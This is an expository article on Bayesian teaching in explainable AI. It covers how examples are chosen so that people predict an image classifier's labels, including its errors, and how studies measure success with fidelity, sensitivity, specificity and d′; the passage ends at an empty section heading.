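# Bayesian teaching of humans by AI systems: whether selected examples make people reproduce a model's classifications, including its errors

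## What it means to teach a person a model's classifications

Bayesian teaching is a method for choosing examples to lead a learner to a predetermined conclusion. A program simulates what the learner would infer from many candidate sets of examples, then selects a set that makes that conclusion likely. Psychologists developed the method to describe how people teach one another. Since 2017, researchers have also used it to explain AI systems to the people who work with them. In these explanations, the intended conclusion is the AI system's output, whether or not it is correct.

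*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants guessed how a robot had labeled photographs. The experimenters told them that the robot had learned to classify images and sometimes made mistakes. In one trial, participants saw a photograph of a barn with a weathervane next to four other photographs, two of barns and two of flagpoles, and had to choose between the labels "Barn" and "Flagpole". The robot had chosen "Flagpole". Participants received no feedback on their guesses after any trial.

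The "robot" is a classifier, a program that takes in an image and outputs one label from a fixed list. Engineers adjust the internal numbers of a network on a large collection of labelled photographs until most of its labels are correct, rather than writing its rules by hand. The resulting rules often depend on features no person would think of using, so people find it hard to guess how the program will label a new image. The target model is the classifier whose labels someone wants to teach. A model error is a case where its label differs from the true one, as with the barn.

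Showing the participant four photographs is a form of explanation by examples. The explainer selects a few of the classifier's training images and lets the person draw conclusions from them, instead of describing the classifier's internal workings. This works with any kind of classifier and relies on people being good at generalising from a few cases.

The target model in the barn experiment was trained on about 100,000 images, but Yang and colleagues had to convey its judgement to participants with only four. To choose them, they used a second program, the learner model (they call it the "explainee model"), which estimates what a person would infer from any given four images. Given two barn images, two flagpole images and the barn photograph to be classified, it returns a probability that the photograph belongs with the flagpoles. The researchers looked for sets of four that made this probability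 high, and the four images they showed are the teaching set. The search in effect favours flagpole pictures that the network represents as similar to the barn photograph, and barn pictures that it represents as dissimilar to that photograph.

So the method selects examples to teach the person the label "Flagpole", even though the photograph shows a barn. Whether it is good to do this depends on what the person learns from the examples.

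### Predicting the label, adopting it, and being right

A person who has seen the four examples could answer two separate questions: which label did the classifier give, and what does the photograph show? Prediction means naming the classifier's label in answer to the first question. In answer to the second, adoption means giving the classifier's label as one's own judgement, and being right means giving the true label. The possible combinations of answers for the barn are as follows.

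| Guess about the classifier | Own judgement of the photograph | Predicts the model's label | Adopts the model's label | Is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagpole | Barn | yes | no | yes |
| Flagpole | Flagpole | yes | yes | no |
| Flagpole | Cannot tell | yes | no | no |
| Barn | Barn | no | no | yes |
| Barn | Flagpole | no | yes | no |

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole". A person who answers "barn" both when asked what the photograph shows and when asked what the classifier will say is right about the photograph but has learned nothing about the classifier. If the person cannot make out the photograph but infers from the examples that the classifier will say "flagpole", they can predict the label without adopting it. Adoption without prediction is unusual but possible. The examples could persuade someone that the photograph shows a flagpole, while the warning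 about the classifier's mistakes leads them to expect it to say "barn".

In the two combinations that matter most in practice, the person correctly predicts that the classifier will call a barn a "flagpole". If they still see a barn, they can catch the mistake, but if they now see a flagpole, they have adopted it and are worse off than before the lesson. Yang and colleagues could not have distinguished these cases, because they asked participants only what the robot would answer, not how they would label the image themselves. They do separate *fidelity*, the agreement between a person's prediction and the classifier's actual label, from accuracy about what the image shows, and they point out that someone can be high on one and low on the other. But their evidence about participants' own judgements is indirect, since they use the true labels as a proxy, reasoning that people are good at this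 kind of image recognition.

Only the classifier's errors distinguish the three outcomes. If it had labelled the barn a barn, a participant who answered "barn" to both questions would have achieved all three, quite possibly by ignoring the examples.

### Belief projection

Yang and colleagues expected that most people who had seen no examples before the barn trial would see a barn and guess that the robot would answer "barn" too. They call this belief projection, which means predicting that the AI will give the answer one believes oneself. The idea comes from research on how people predict each other. People commonly predict what someone else will prefer or conclude by starting from their own preferences and beliefs, then adjusting. Yang and colleagues proposed that people treat an unfamiliar AI system the same way.

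Someone who projects their own judgement onto the classifier will predict it well when it is correct and badly when it errs, and the gap should widen as the images get easier. A person who can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier will not expect the classifier to confuse them, while someone who doesn't know dogs is unsure of the answer and so is readier to believe that the classifier got it wrong. Knowledge of the subject therefore makes a person worse at anticipating the classifier's errors. Yang and colleagues found this pattern, and participants who were given no explanation came closer to it than to random guessing.

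"Projection" may not be the right name for this pattern. A participant might guess "barn" because they assume the machine classifies the photograph as they do, which is projection, or because they think these machines are usually right and "barn" is the right answer. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same guess in every trial of this kind, so a task that collects only predictions cannot distinguish them. The difference may not matter much for teaching, since in both cases the examples have to move the person away from "barn" as a guess about the machine. It matters more for whether people adopt the machine's answer themselves, because a participant who trusts the machine's accuracy has some reason to look at the photograph again once convinced that it answered "flagpole".

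Saliency maps, like examples, can change a participant's guess. In some versions of the trial, each image also carried a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of the image that most affected the classifier's label. On the barn photograph, the overlay gives the weathervane more weight than the building. A participant can see from this that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image, without having to see any resemblance between the barn and a flagpole.

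### From the rectangle game to AI systems

The idea of choosing examples by simulating the learner predates its use on classifiers. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman presented it at a cognitive science conference in 2008, along with an experiment they called the rectangle game. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) worked out the full theory and tested it on several kinds of concept.

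In the rectangle game, a teacher sees a rectangle on a square board and marks a few points for a learner who does not see it. Points inside the rectangle become green circles and points outside become red crosses, and the learner uses these marks to draw the rectangle. Every point inside is a true example, but some are far more useful than others. Two points close together near the middle fit many rectangles, while two points in opposite corners rule out all the smaller ones. If the learner assumes that the teacher chose the points carefully, the corner points also make larger rectangles unlikely, because a teacher with a larger rectangle in mind would have put the points further apart.

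The 2014 model turns this reasoning into a calculation. The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe strongly in the correct answer. The learner interprets the examples knowing that the teacher chose them for that purpose. Each one's behaviour depends on the other's, so the calculation updates each in turn until neither changes.

Shafto and colleagues had 73 undergraduates play the game. The 18 who taught behaved much as the model predicts. When they marked points inside the rectangle, they strongly preferred the corners (a share of 0.87, after correction for area, against 0.13 for the rest of the rectangle). When they marked points outside it, they put almost all of them in the strip nearest its edge. Random choice would have spread the points evenly. Participants in the learner's role, told that a teacher had picked the points, drew rectangles with those points in the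 corners. A comparison group with no teacher to choose for them showed no significant tendency to do so.

The learners had no teacher. A computer had placed the points according to a few preset patterns, and the participants drew tight rectangles because they believed someone helpful had chosen the points. Participants in the other group picked their own two points to ask about, so the groups differed in more than their beliefs about the source. Still, the result suggests that the belief in a well-informed, well-meaning teacher itself affects what people conclude, even when no such teacher exists.

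More recent work supports the general account but finds it incomplete. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach short bead patterns by designing a single necklace. A model of this type described their choices better than a model that picks at random among all the necklaces containing the patterns. But when 295 other people tried to learn the patterns, they did better with necklaces made by human teachers than with necklaces generated by the model. The human teachers seem to have used knowledge about learners that the model didn't include, perhaps that people read a necklace from left to right.

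In all of this work, the teacher knows the correct answer. Shafto and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it is harmless in the rectangle game. It is no longer harmless when the method is used to explain machine-learning systems, as Yang and Shafto proposed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2017). They replaced the correct answer with the target model. The examples would be a small subset of the training data, chosen so that a learner who saw only that subset would probably reach the same conclusions as the system had reached from all of it. Yang and Shafto also simplified the theory to a single step, in which the teacher anticipates the learner without back-and-forth reasoning. Their equation has terms for the target model and the learner's inference, but none for whether the model is correct.

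Yang and Shafto say little about this substitution, and in places their wording does not distinguish predicting a model's classifications from adopting them. They cite earlier work as evidence that the method can help people predict a model's behaviour. In that work, a program sorted images into categories of its own and then selected examples of each. People who saw the selected examples recovered the program's categories more accurately than people who saw, for instance, the images that the program rated most probable. A few lines later, Yang and Shafto write that the method can "push human's judgment to align with those of machine learning models", which is a different claim. The difference hardly arose in the earlier study because the program had invented the categories, so there was no separate fact for it to get wrong, as there is with barns and flagpoles.

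Their list of what an explanation should achieve comes from a 2016 research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. An explanation should help users predict the system's outputs, understand the reasons for them, understand when the system would fail, develop trust in it, and know how to correct it. The list does not include whether users' own judgements change. But to know when a system fails and how to correct it, users must still be able to recognise the barn themselves.

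(The phrase has since acquired an unrelated meaning: Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use it for training language models to imitate a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so that there the machine is the pupil.)

### Two questions for experiments

The first question is whether people who see a selected teaching set predict the target model's wrong labels more often than people who see no examples or examples that were not selected for teaching. A rise in overall agreement with the model would not settle this, since it could come entirely from the cases the model gets right.

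The second question is whether the person still agrees with the model after the prediction task. Suppose someone then asks what is in the photograph, without mentioning robots. Answering "flagpole" would mean the lesson changed what the person believes about the world, whereas answering "barn" would mean the person learned a fact about the classifier.

There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* reports two experiments with a system that predicted salaries. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. Afterwards, they gave higher estimates of how much the factors involved *cause* a person's salary than participants who saw only the prediction. Their estimates of how well those factors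 *predict* salary did not rise in the same way. An explanation of the system's output had therefore changed what participants believed about the causes of real salaries. However, the experiments did not use teaching sets, and beliefs about what causes salaries are probably easier to change than judgements about whether something is a barn.

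## How the examples are selected

The four photographs in the barn trial came from a short formula, the teaching equation. It gives the probability with which a program should choose each possible teaching set. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, present a general form of it, which in slightly different notation reads:

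P_T(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) × P(D) ÷ [ Σ P_L(Θ | D′) × P(D′) ]

Here D is a teaching set, Θ (theta) is the target inference, and the vertical bar means "given". The target inference is the conclusion the examples should lead to. It can be anything about the classifier that users want to understand, from its internal parameters to its label for one photograph. In the barn trial, it is the label "Flagpole" for the barn photograph.

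The learner model, P_L(Θ | D), gives the probability that someone who has seen the set D will arrive at Θ. When Θ is the label of a single image, this probability is the simulated fidelity. P(D) is the prior over sets, the weight that a designer gives each set before running the learner model. The designer can use it to favour small sets or sets that need few resources, or to exclude some kinds of set. The sum in the square brackets runs over all candidate sets D′ and only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

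In the barn experiment, Yang and colleagues gave every candidate set the same prior, so the probability of choosing a set is proportional to its simulated fidelity. A set that is twice as likely as another to lead the learner model to "Flagpole" is twice as likely to be shown.

The sum in the denominator can be very long, but a designer often doesn't need to compute it. It is the same for every set, so the best set is the one with the largest numerator. A designer can instead draw sets at random in proportion to their probabilities, which Yang, Folke and Shafto recommend for seeing how much worse the near-best explanations are.

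This rule picks typical examples only by coincidence. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) describes how someone teaching a child about birds could choose robins and sparrows, which are representative, or penguins and ostriches, which show how varied birds can be. According to the paper's summary of Shafto and colleagues' theory, the examples need not mirror the data they come from.

### Searching through the candidates

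The target model in the barn experiment was a modified version of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, and the photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection sorted into 1,000 categories. To build each trial, Yang and colleagues started with a target image, the model's label for it, and one alternative label. When the model was wrong, the alternative was the true category, which is why the labels in the barn example were "Flagpole" and "Barn". When the model was right, the alternative was one of the two categories it was most likely to confuse with the correct one.

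Next, the program needed candidate sets, each with two images from the flagpole category and two from the barn category. A category of 1,000 images contains about 500,000 different pairs, so two categories of that size give about 250 billion possible sets. Yang and colleagues put the number for their data on the order of 10¹¹, or 100 billion. They searched only a million sets, made by drawing 1,000 random pairs from each category and combining every flagpole pair with every barn pair.

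The researchers then used the learner model to compute the simulated fidelity of the candidates, and chose a set that scored above 0.8. The four images that participants saw therefore scored well, but they were not necessarily the best set of the million, let alone of the 100 billion. For larger teaching sets, Yang and colleagues suggest more efficient methods, such as genetic algorithms, which repeatedly recombine the most promising candidates.

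The same search supplied the examples for a comparison group. For this group, the researchers chose sets whose simulated fidelity was spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the 150 trials. They call these examples "random", which is a little misleading because blind draws might not be spread so evenly. By design, about 30 of the trials had a simulated fidelity below 0.2. In those trials, the four images counted as strong evidence against the classifier's label in the learner model.

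### The learner model

ResNet-50 converts a photograph into a long list of numbers called features, and its final layer converts the features into a label. Yang and colleagues replaced that layer with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical model that treats each category as a cloud of points. They needed a learner model that could take in four examples and return a probability for one of two labels, which the original layer cannot do.

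PLDA represents each image as a point determined by its features. The images in a category form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around that category's centre, and the centres form another Gaussian cloud around zero. Training shifts, rotates and rescales the features so that the variance within each category is 1, and estimates the variance between the centres, Ψ (psi), from the data. If Ψ is large, the categories are far apart relative to their width.

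The learner model has the same features as the target model, the same rescaling and the same Ψ. It lacks only the centres of the two categories in the trial, which it has to estimate from two examples each. Suppose for simplicity that there is just one feature, and that the two flagpole examples lie at u₁ and u₂. The learner model's prediction of where another flagpole would lie is then a bell curve with

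mean = Ψ ÷ (2Ψ + 1) × (u₁ + u₂)

variance = Ψ ÷ (2Ψ + 1) + 1

The mean is a little closer to zero than the average of the two examples, because two examples are weak evidence about where the centre lies and centres tend to lie around zero. The variance is the sum of Ψ ÷ (2Ψ + 1), for uncertainty about the centre, and 1, for the scatter of individual flagpoles around it. With many features, the same formula applies to each.

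The two barn examples produce a second bell curve in the same way. Let F be the height of the flagpole curve at the position of the target image, and B the height of the barn curve there. If the target model's label is "Flagpole", then

simulated fidelity = F ÷ (F + B)

This last step treats both labels as equally likely before any examples are shown. A person who projects their own judgement onto the classifier starts out strongly favouring "Barn", but the formula does not include this initial preference.

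### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. The between-category variance Ψ is 4 and the within-category variance is 1. The flagpoles in the training data are centred at 1.5 and the barns at −2. The barn photograph lies at 0, closer to the flagpoles' centre than to the barns', so the target model labels it "Flagpole". With these values, the mean of each curve is 4/9 of the sum of the two examples, and its variance is 13/9, or about 1.44.

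| Teaching set | Flagpole examples | Barn examples | Mean of flagpole curve | Mean of barn curve | Simulated fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.5 and 1.5 | −2 and −2 | 1.33 | −1.78 | 0.62 |
| Persuasive | 0.5 and 1 | −3 and −2.5 | 0.67 | −2.44 | 0.87 |
| Misleading | 3 and 3 | −1 and −0.5 | 2.67 | −0.67 | 0.09 |

For the typical set, the flagpole curve has a height of 0.179 at the photograph's position and the barn curve a height of 0.111. The learner model's probability for "Flagpole" is therefore 0.179 divided by the total of 0.290, or 0.62. The persuasive set moves the flagpole curve towards the photograph and the barn curve away from it. The misleading set does the opposite, and the learner model's odds are then about ten to one for "Barn".

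Only the persuasive set passes the threshold of 0.8. If the program drew one set from only these three, with probability proportional to simulated fidelity, it would choose the persuasive set 55% of the time, the typical set 39% and the misleading set 6%.

The photograph is a borderline case, so the most representative examples of the two categories fail the test, although they come closest to showing what the target model learned from its data. With all its training images available, the target model would give "Flagpole" a probability of only about 0.71 in a choice between the two labels. The persuasive set leaves the learner model at 0.87, more confident than the target model. A set that exactly reproduced the target model's confidence would fall below the threshold, and the search would reject it. The method as Yang and colleagues used it conveys which label the target model gave but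 tends to hide how close the decision was.

The formula also depends only on the sum of the two examples from a category. Flagpoles at −5 and 6.5 would score the same as flagpoles at 0.5 and 1. A person probably wouldn't learn the same thing from two very different photographs as from two similar ones.

### Two ways to teach an error

The learner model uses each example's position and the category it comes from. The calculation is the same whether or not a photograph in the flagpole group really shows a flagpole, so there are two ways to lead someone to label a photograph of a barn "Flagpole".

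One option is to use examples that carry the target model's own wrong labels. If the model has labelled other barns as flagpoles, those photographs join the pool of flagpole examples, and the search will often select them over actual flagpoles. In the illustration, the border between the two labels lies at −0.25, halfway between the centres. Most of the few barns on the flagpole side lie just past the border, close to the photograph at 0. Replacing the flagpoles in the persuasive set with two such barns at exactly 0 would raise the simulated fidelity from 0.87 to 0.89.

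The other way is to label every example correctly and rely only on which examples are chosen. In the persuasive set, for instance, both examples labeled "flagpole" can be real flagpoles, and both labeled "barn" can be real barns.

People learn different things from mislabelled and correctly labelled examples. Someone who sees a barn among images labelled as flagpoles has direct evidence that the classifier makes this kind of mistake, provided they can recognise a barn. If they can't tell the categories apart, as with two breeds of terrier, the wrong labels may teach them the wrong breeds. When the examples are labelled correctly, checking the labels would not reveal the classifier's error, so the person has to notice the resemblance that caused it.

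The experiments on Bayesian teaching differ on this point, and not all of them are clear about it.

In *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018) say explicitly that they used the model's labels. Their target model sorted 484 photographs of children's faces by emotion, and they drew the examples from the model's groups. According to the dataset, 61 of the faces were fearful, but the model put 84 in its fearful group. So at least 23 of those 84, more than a quarter, showed some other emotion, and any of them could appear as an example of the fearful category. Vong and colleagues confirm that the teaching sets sometimes contained such faces.

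It is less clear whether the barn experiment used the dataset's categories or the model's. Yang and colleagues write that they sampled two examples from each of the two categories, and they told participants on the screen that the examples "belong to the category" in question, but both statements fit either reading. The saliency maps suggest that the categories were the dataset's. For a target image, the researchers computed the map for the label that the model had predicted, but for an example, they computed it for "the category from which the example is sampled". They would have had little reason to make this distinction if they had grouped the examples by predicted label. Most likely, then, participants saw correctly labelled examples and could learn the model's errors only from which examples were selected.

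*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on unaltered photographs that people find easy but classifiers confidently get wrong. It also describes two examples from each category without specifying whose labels it used.

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used a classifier that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They trained the learner model on the classifier's labels, including wrong ones, but showed the participants, most of them radiology residents, both the classifier's label and the true diagnosis for every example. Of these four experiments, only this one explicitly told participants which teaching examples the classifier had mislabeled.

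### Variants of the method

These experiments also differ in what the examples are supposed to teach, and in how the learner model works.

| Experiment | Material | Target inference | Learner model | Candidate sets | Labels on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues | Faces | Average of a category | PLDA | All sets of three from the category | The model's |
| Yang and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Label of one image | PLDA | One million per trial | Probably the true ones |
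| Folke and colleagues | Standard and adversarial photographs | Label of one image | Bayesian logistic layer | 200 per trial | Probably the true ones |
| Folke and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Label of one image | Two soft thresholds | 10,000 per image | The model's, with the truth alongside |

In the faces experiment, the target inference was the centre of a category as the model had learned it from all the images. The program scored a set of three faces by how probable that centre would be for a learner who had seen only those three. Even the model's largest group, with 95 faces, had a manageable 138,415 possible sets of three.

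This approach selects examples for one category at a time, regardless of the image the participant has to classify. Every fearful face therefore comes with much the same teaching set, even if the face is borderline. In the worked example, this approach would favour something close to the typical set, which leaves the learner model at 0.62. Vong and colleagues found that many sets with low scores still led both the learner model and the participants to the classifier's label, and they proposed choosing examples for the particular image. They had already used the formula F ÷ (F + B), with three examples per category, but only to check afterwards how well the simulation matched people's answers. The barn experiment used the formula to select the examples.

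Choosing examples for a single image, rather than for a whole category, makes the method much better suited to teaching errors, because an error concerns one image and the category's average may contain little information about it. But the four photographs chosen for one barn are not meant to show how the classifier treats barns in general. A participant who learns from them to expect the label "Flagpole" may have learned nothing that applies to the next trial.

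Replacing the final layer of ResNet-50 with PLDA also made it less accurate. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the resulting classifier's top label was correct only 53% of the time. The unmodified ResNet-50 would probably not have made some of the errors that participants had to predict in the barn experiment. Folke and colleagues built a different learner model for the adversarial photographs, and a version of the network with the same kind of probabilistic final layer reached 76%, which they describe as close to the original network's accuracy.

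The learner model for the adversarial photographs uses logistic regression. Logistic regression draws a border between two categories by giving each feature a weight, whereas PLDA describes each category as a cloud. The Bayesian version has a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. For every candidate set, the program started from a prior distribution, trained the learner model on the four examples for 128 rounds, and averaged its predictions over 100 random draws of the weights. Because this takes far longer than evaluating a formula, the researchers drew only 200 candidate sets per trial and kept the first one whose simulated fidelity was above 0.8. They dropped one of the 90 planned trials because none of its 200 sets passed.

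In this version, Folke and colleagues centred the prior on weights from training ResNet-50's final layer on all of ImageNet. Such weights lead the network to its label, so the learner model should usually lean towards that label before it receives any examples. The PLDA version starts from even odds. A simulated fidelity of 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence here that the four examples would persuade someone who doesn't already agree with the network's label.

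In the X-ray experiment, the classifier was a network called AlbuNet, which estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a region with pneumothorax. An image is classified as positive if enough of its pixels have a high enough probability. Folke and colleagues replaced the two sharp cut-offs in this rule with gradual ones, described by four parameters. The target model's parameters came from the whole training set, and the learner model's came from the four examples in the teaching set. Both models used the same pixel probabilities, so the learner model only had to learn how to turn them into a diagnosis.

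Here, the prior over sets allows only those with exactly one correct positive diagnosis, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case. Half of every teaching set therefore consists of errors, whether or not the classifier is right about the X-ray in question. A designer who wants people to know that a system makes mistakes can use the prior to ensure that every set includes some. The learner model then determines only which mistakes people see.

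From 10,000 random sets of this kind, the researchers chose among those for which the learner model's probability for the classifier's diagnosis was within one in a million of certainty. This threshold probably isn't far more demanding than one of 0.8, because a model with four adjustable numbers can fit four examples very closely, and such a fit tends to produce extreme probabilities. The two thresholds also belong to different learner models, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which set of examples would be more convincing to a person.

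### Treating pixels as examples

The teaching equation also works on parts of an image. Yang and colleagues applied it to the pixels of a single photograph, which produced a saliency map.

In place of a teaching set, the equation now has a mask, which covers some parts of the photograph and leaves others visible. In place of the learner model, it has ResNet-50 itself, which receives the masked photograph and returns the probability of the label. A mask is a good "example" if the visible parts are enough to produce that label:

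Q(mask | label, photograph) ∝ g(label | photograph, mask) × p(mask)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", g is the network's probability for the label, and p(mask) is the prior over masks. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random masks from this prior. Each mask consists of smooth patches, typically about a tenth of the image's width. They ran the network on the photograph under each mask and averaged the masks, weighting each in proportion to g. Pixels that tend to be visible when the label is probable are bright in the average.

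Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are only three masks for the barn photograph. The model gives "Flagpole" a probability of 0.9 when the mask shows only the weathervane, 0.1 when it shows only the building, and 0.2 when it shows only the sky. Each mask's weight is its probability divided by the total of 1.2. In the saliency map, the weathervane therefore gets 0.75, the building 0.08 and the sky 0.17.

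Yang and colleagues use an average instead of the single best mask because the best mask may show too little. In their example of a photograph with seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one of them is enough for the label "goldfish", but a useful map should highlight all seven.

The calculation is the same as in RISE, a method for producing saliency maps that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, except for how the random masks are generated. Yang, Folke and Shafto treat RISE as a special case of Bayesian teaching, and they fit several other popular explanation methods into the same scheme. This gives the methods a common vocabulary, but deriving a RISE map from a theory of teaching does not make the map more informative.

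The saliency map also lacks a model of the person being taught, the feature that distinguishes Bayesian teaching from other ways of choosing examples. The learner model represents a person when the method selects whole images, but when it selects pixels, the "learner" is the network itself, already trained on all 1,000 categories. The map therefore shows which parts of the photograph would lead the network to classify it as a flagpole.

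In the barn experiment, the label came from the modified network with the PLDA layer, but the original ResNet-50 scored the masks. When the two networks disagree about a photograph, the map shows which parts of it support the label according to the original network, even though that network would have given a different label. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the networks disagreed.

In the X-ray experiment, Folke and colleagues avoided the problem by displaying AlbuNet's probability for each pixel instead of deriving the maps from the teaching equation. The classifier computes its diagnosis from these same probabilities.

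## How success is measured

A teaching set's simulated fidelity is a forecast of what a person will conclude from it, so researchers have to test that forecast on people. In most of these tests, participants predict the model's output for a series of inputs, and their score is the share of predictions that match.

### The prediction task

Yang and colleagues used a two-alternative forced choice, a task in which participants must pick one of two labels, so guessing scores 50%. Each participant predicted the classifier's label for 150 images. One of the two options was always the true label. The classifier had chosen the true label for 50 of the images and the other option for the remaining 100. Participants who recognised an image therefore had to predict whether the classifier had labelled it correctly.

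This format makes errors easier to predict than in ordinary use. A participant who suspects that the classifier got the barn wrong only has to reject "Barn", which leaves "Flagpole". With no options on the screen, they would have to think of "Flagpole" themselves, out of the 83 categories in the experiment.

The lack of feedback also matters, because the classifier was wrong in two trials out of three. With feedback, participants would soon have learned this and could have raised their scores by guessing every time that the classifier was wrong, without looking at the examples.

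Other researchers separate learning from testing. In *ConSim* (2025), a protocol for evaluating explanations, the predictor first sees examples with the model's outputs, then predicts the model's outputs for new inputs. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people make 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. A separate test phase can show whether people apply what they learned to new cases. The barn experiment could not show this, because every image came with its own four examples.

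### Fidelity, sensitivity and specificity

Fidelity is the share of all cases in which a person's prediction matches the model's label. Sensitivity is the same share among the cases that the model gets right, and specificity is the same share among the cases that it gets wrong. If a is the proportion of cases that the model gets right, then

fidelity = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × specificity

Fidelity is thus a weighted average whose weights depend on which images the experimenter chose. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with three idealised participants. One guesses at random, one predicts the classifier perfectly, and one always knows what the image shows and assumes the classifier will label it correctly. The table shows their scores in the barn experiment, where a was one third, and in a test with a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

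| Participant | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity, a = 1/3 | Fidelity, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predicts perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows the truth and projects it | 100% | 0% | 33% | 90% |

The participant who projects their own classifications onto the model behaves the same way in both tests, but scores below chance in one and appears to know the classifier well in the other. A fidelity of 90% is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless sensitivity and specificity are reported with it.

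Average accuracy can also hide a difference between two methods. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) compared Bayesian teaching with its own method, which adapts the examples to what each user already knows. After studying 20 examples, participants predicted a classifier's labels for 15 new photographs of birds, six of which the classifier had got wrong. Overall accuracy was similar in the two groups, but on the six errors the I-CEE group predicted the classifier's label 46.3% of the time, against 40.3% for Bayesian teaching. If overall accuracy had been exactly equal, the identity above implies that the I-CEE group would have done 4 points worse on the photographs that the classifier got right. The gain on the errors is also small, at about a third of a photograph per person.

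Specificity can't be calculated in some experiments because the AI system makes no errors. Baer and colleagues simulated a system that never made a mistake, and asked people to predict how it would classify curves on a graph. They chose curves because participants have no prior opinion about them, which removes the problem of belief projection. Participants who saw fully accurate explanations predicted 69% of the labels correctly. This result is evidence about whether explanations can convey a rule, but not about whether they help people anticipate errors.

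### Spotting errors or merely suspecting them

If specificity rises after people see a teaching set, they may have become better at telling the classifier's errors from its correct labels, or they may just have become more suspicious and started predicting errors more often, whether or not the classifier made one.

Participants can raise their fidelity by predicting more errors, even if they don't know which images the classifier mislabels. If a participant knows what every image shows but predicts an error at random in a share s of the trials, their specificity is s and their sensitivity is 1 − s. When the classifier is correct in a third of the trials (a = 1/3), their fidelity is (1 + s) ÷ 3, so each ten-point increase in s adds about three points. A participant who predicts an error in every trial reaches 67%, well above the guesser. With equal numbers of errors and correct labels, fidelity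 stays at 50% whatever the value of s.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, recommend including more of the model's errors in a test than would occur naturally, so that scores reflect how well people predict the model's behaviour and not just whether they know the right answers. This is good advice until errors make up more than half the test. The test then begins to reward people for assuming the model is wrong, whether or not they understand its errors, as in the barn experiment.

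Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate the two explanations. Here the signal is a model error. The theory assumes that each image gives the participant an impression of how likely the classifier is to have mislabelled it. These impressions vary, forming one bell curve for errors and another for correct labels. The participant predicts an error whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. A participant who lowers the criterion catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The participant gets better at telling errors from correct labels only if the curves move further apart.

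The measure of that ability is d′ ("d-prime"), which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. In the prediction task,

d′ = z(specificity) − z(1 − sensitivity)

where z(p) is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Specificity is the rate at which the person catches errors, and 1 − sensitivity is the rate of false alarms. When the two rates are equal, d′ is 0. (Many psychologists call d′ itself "sensitivity", which is a different use of the word.)

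In the following invented example, specificity doubles in both groups that see a teaching set.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Fidelity, a = 1/3 | Fidelity, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 90% | 20% | 0.44 | 43% | 83% |
| More suspicious | 75.6% | 40% | 0.44 | 52% | 72% |
| Better at spotting errors | 90% | 40% | 1.03 | 57% | 85% |

For the group without examples, d′ = z(0.2) − z(0.1) = −0.84 − (−1.28) = 0.44. The suspicious group has the same d′, because its false alarms rise from 10% to 24.4% along with its correct suspicions. Yet its fidelity is almost 9 points higher than that of the group without examples in a test where two thirds of the classifier's labels are errors. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, the suspicious group's fidelity would be 11 points lower.

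Sometimes only the criterion shifts. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, alone or with various kinds of AI assistance. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before they said that the theme was present, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

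The normal quantile is infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers adjust the rates slightly before calculating d′. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. With 100 errors and 50 correct labels, this adjustment gives a perfect predictor a d′ of about 4.9. It gives the pure projector −0.25 instead of 0, only because the numbers of errors and correct labels differ.

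A more serious problem is that a person can have a positive d′ without knowing anything about the classifier. For example, someone who only projects, always predicting that the classifier will give their own answer, might recognise 95% of the images it gets right but only 80% of those it gets wrong, since photographs that confuse a classifier often confuse people too. Their sensitivity would be 95%, their specificity 20% and their d′ 0.80.

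Poché and colleagues had language models stand in for people and predict text classifiers' labels, half of which were wrong. A language model that always gave the true label would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 after seeing only the names of the categories and nothing about the classifiers. To reach 0.7, they had to match at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. They most likely did so because they made some of the same mistakes themselves.

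### The comparisons a study needs

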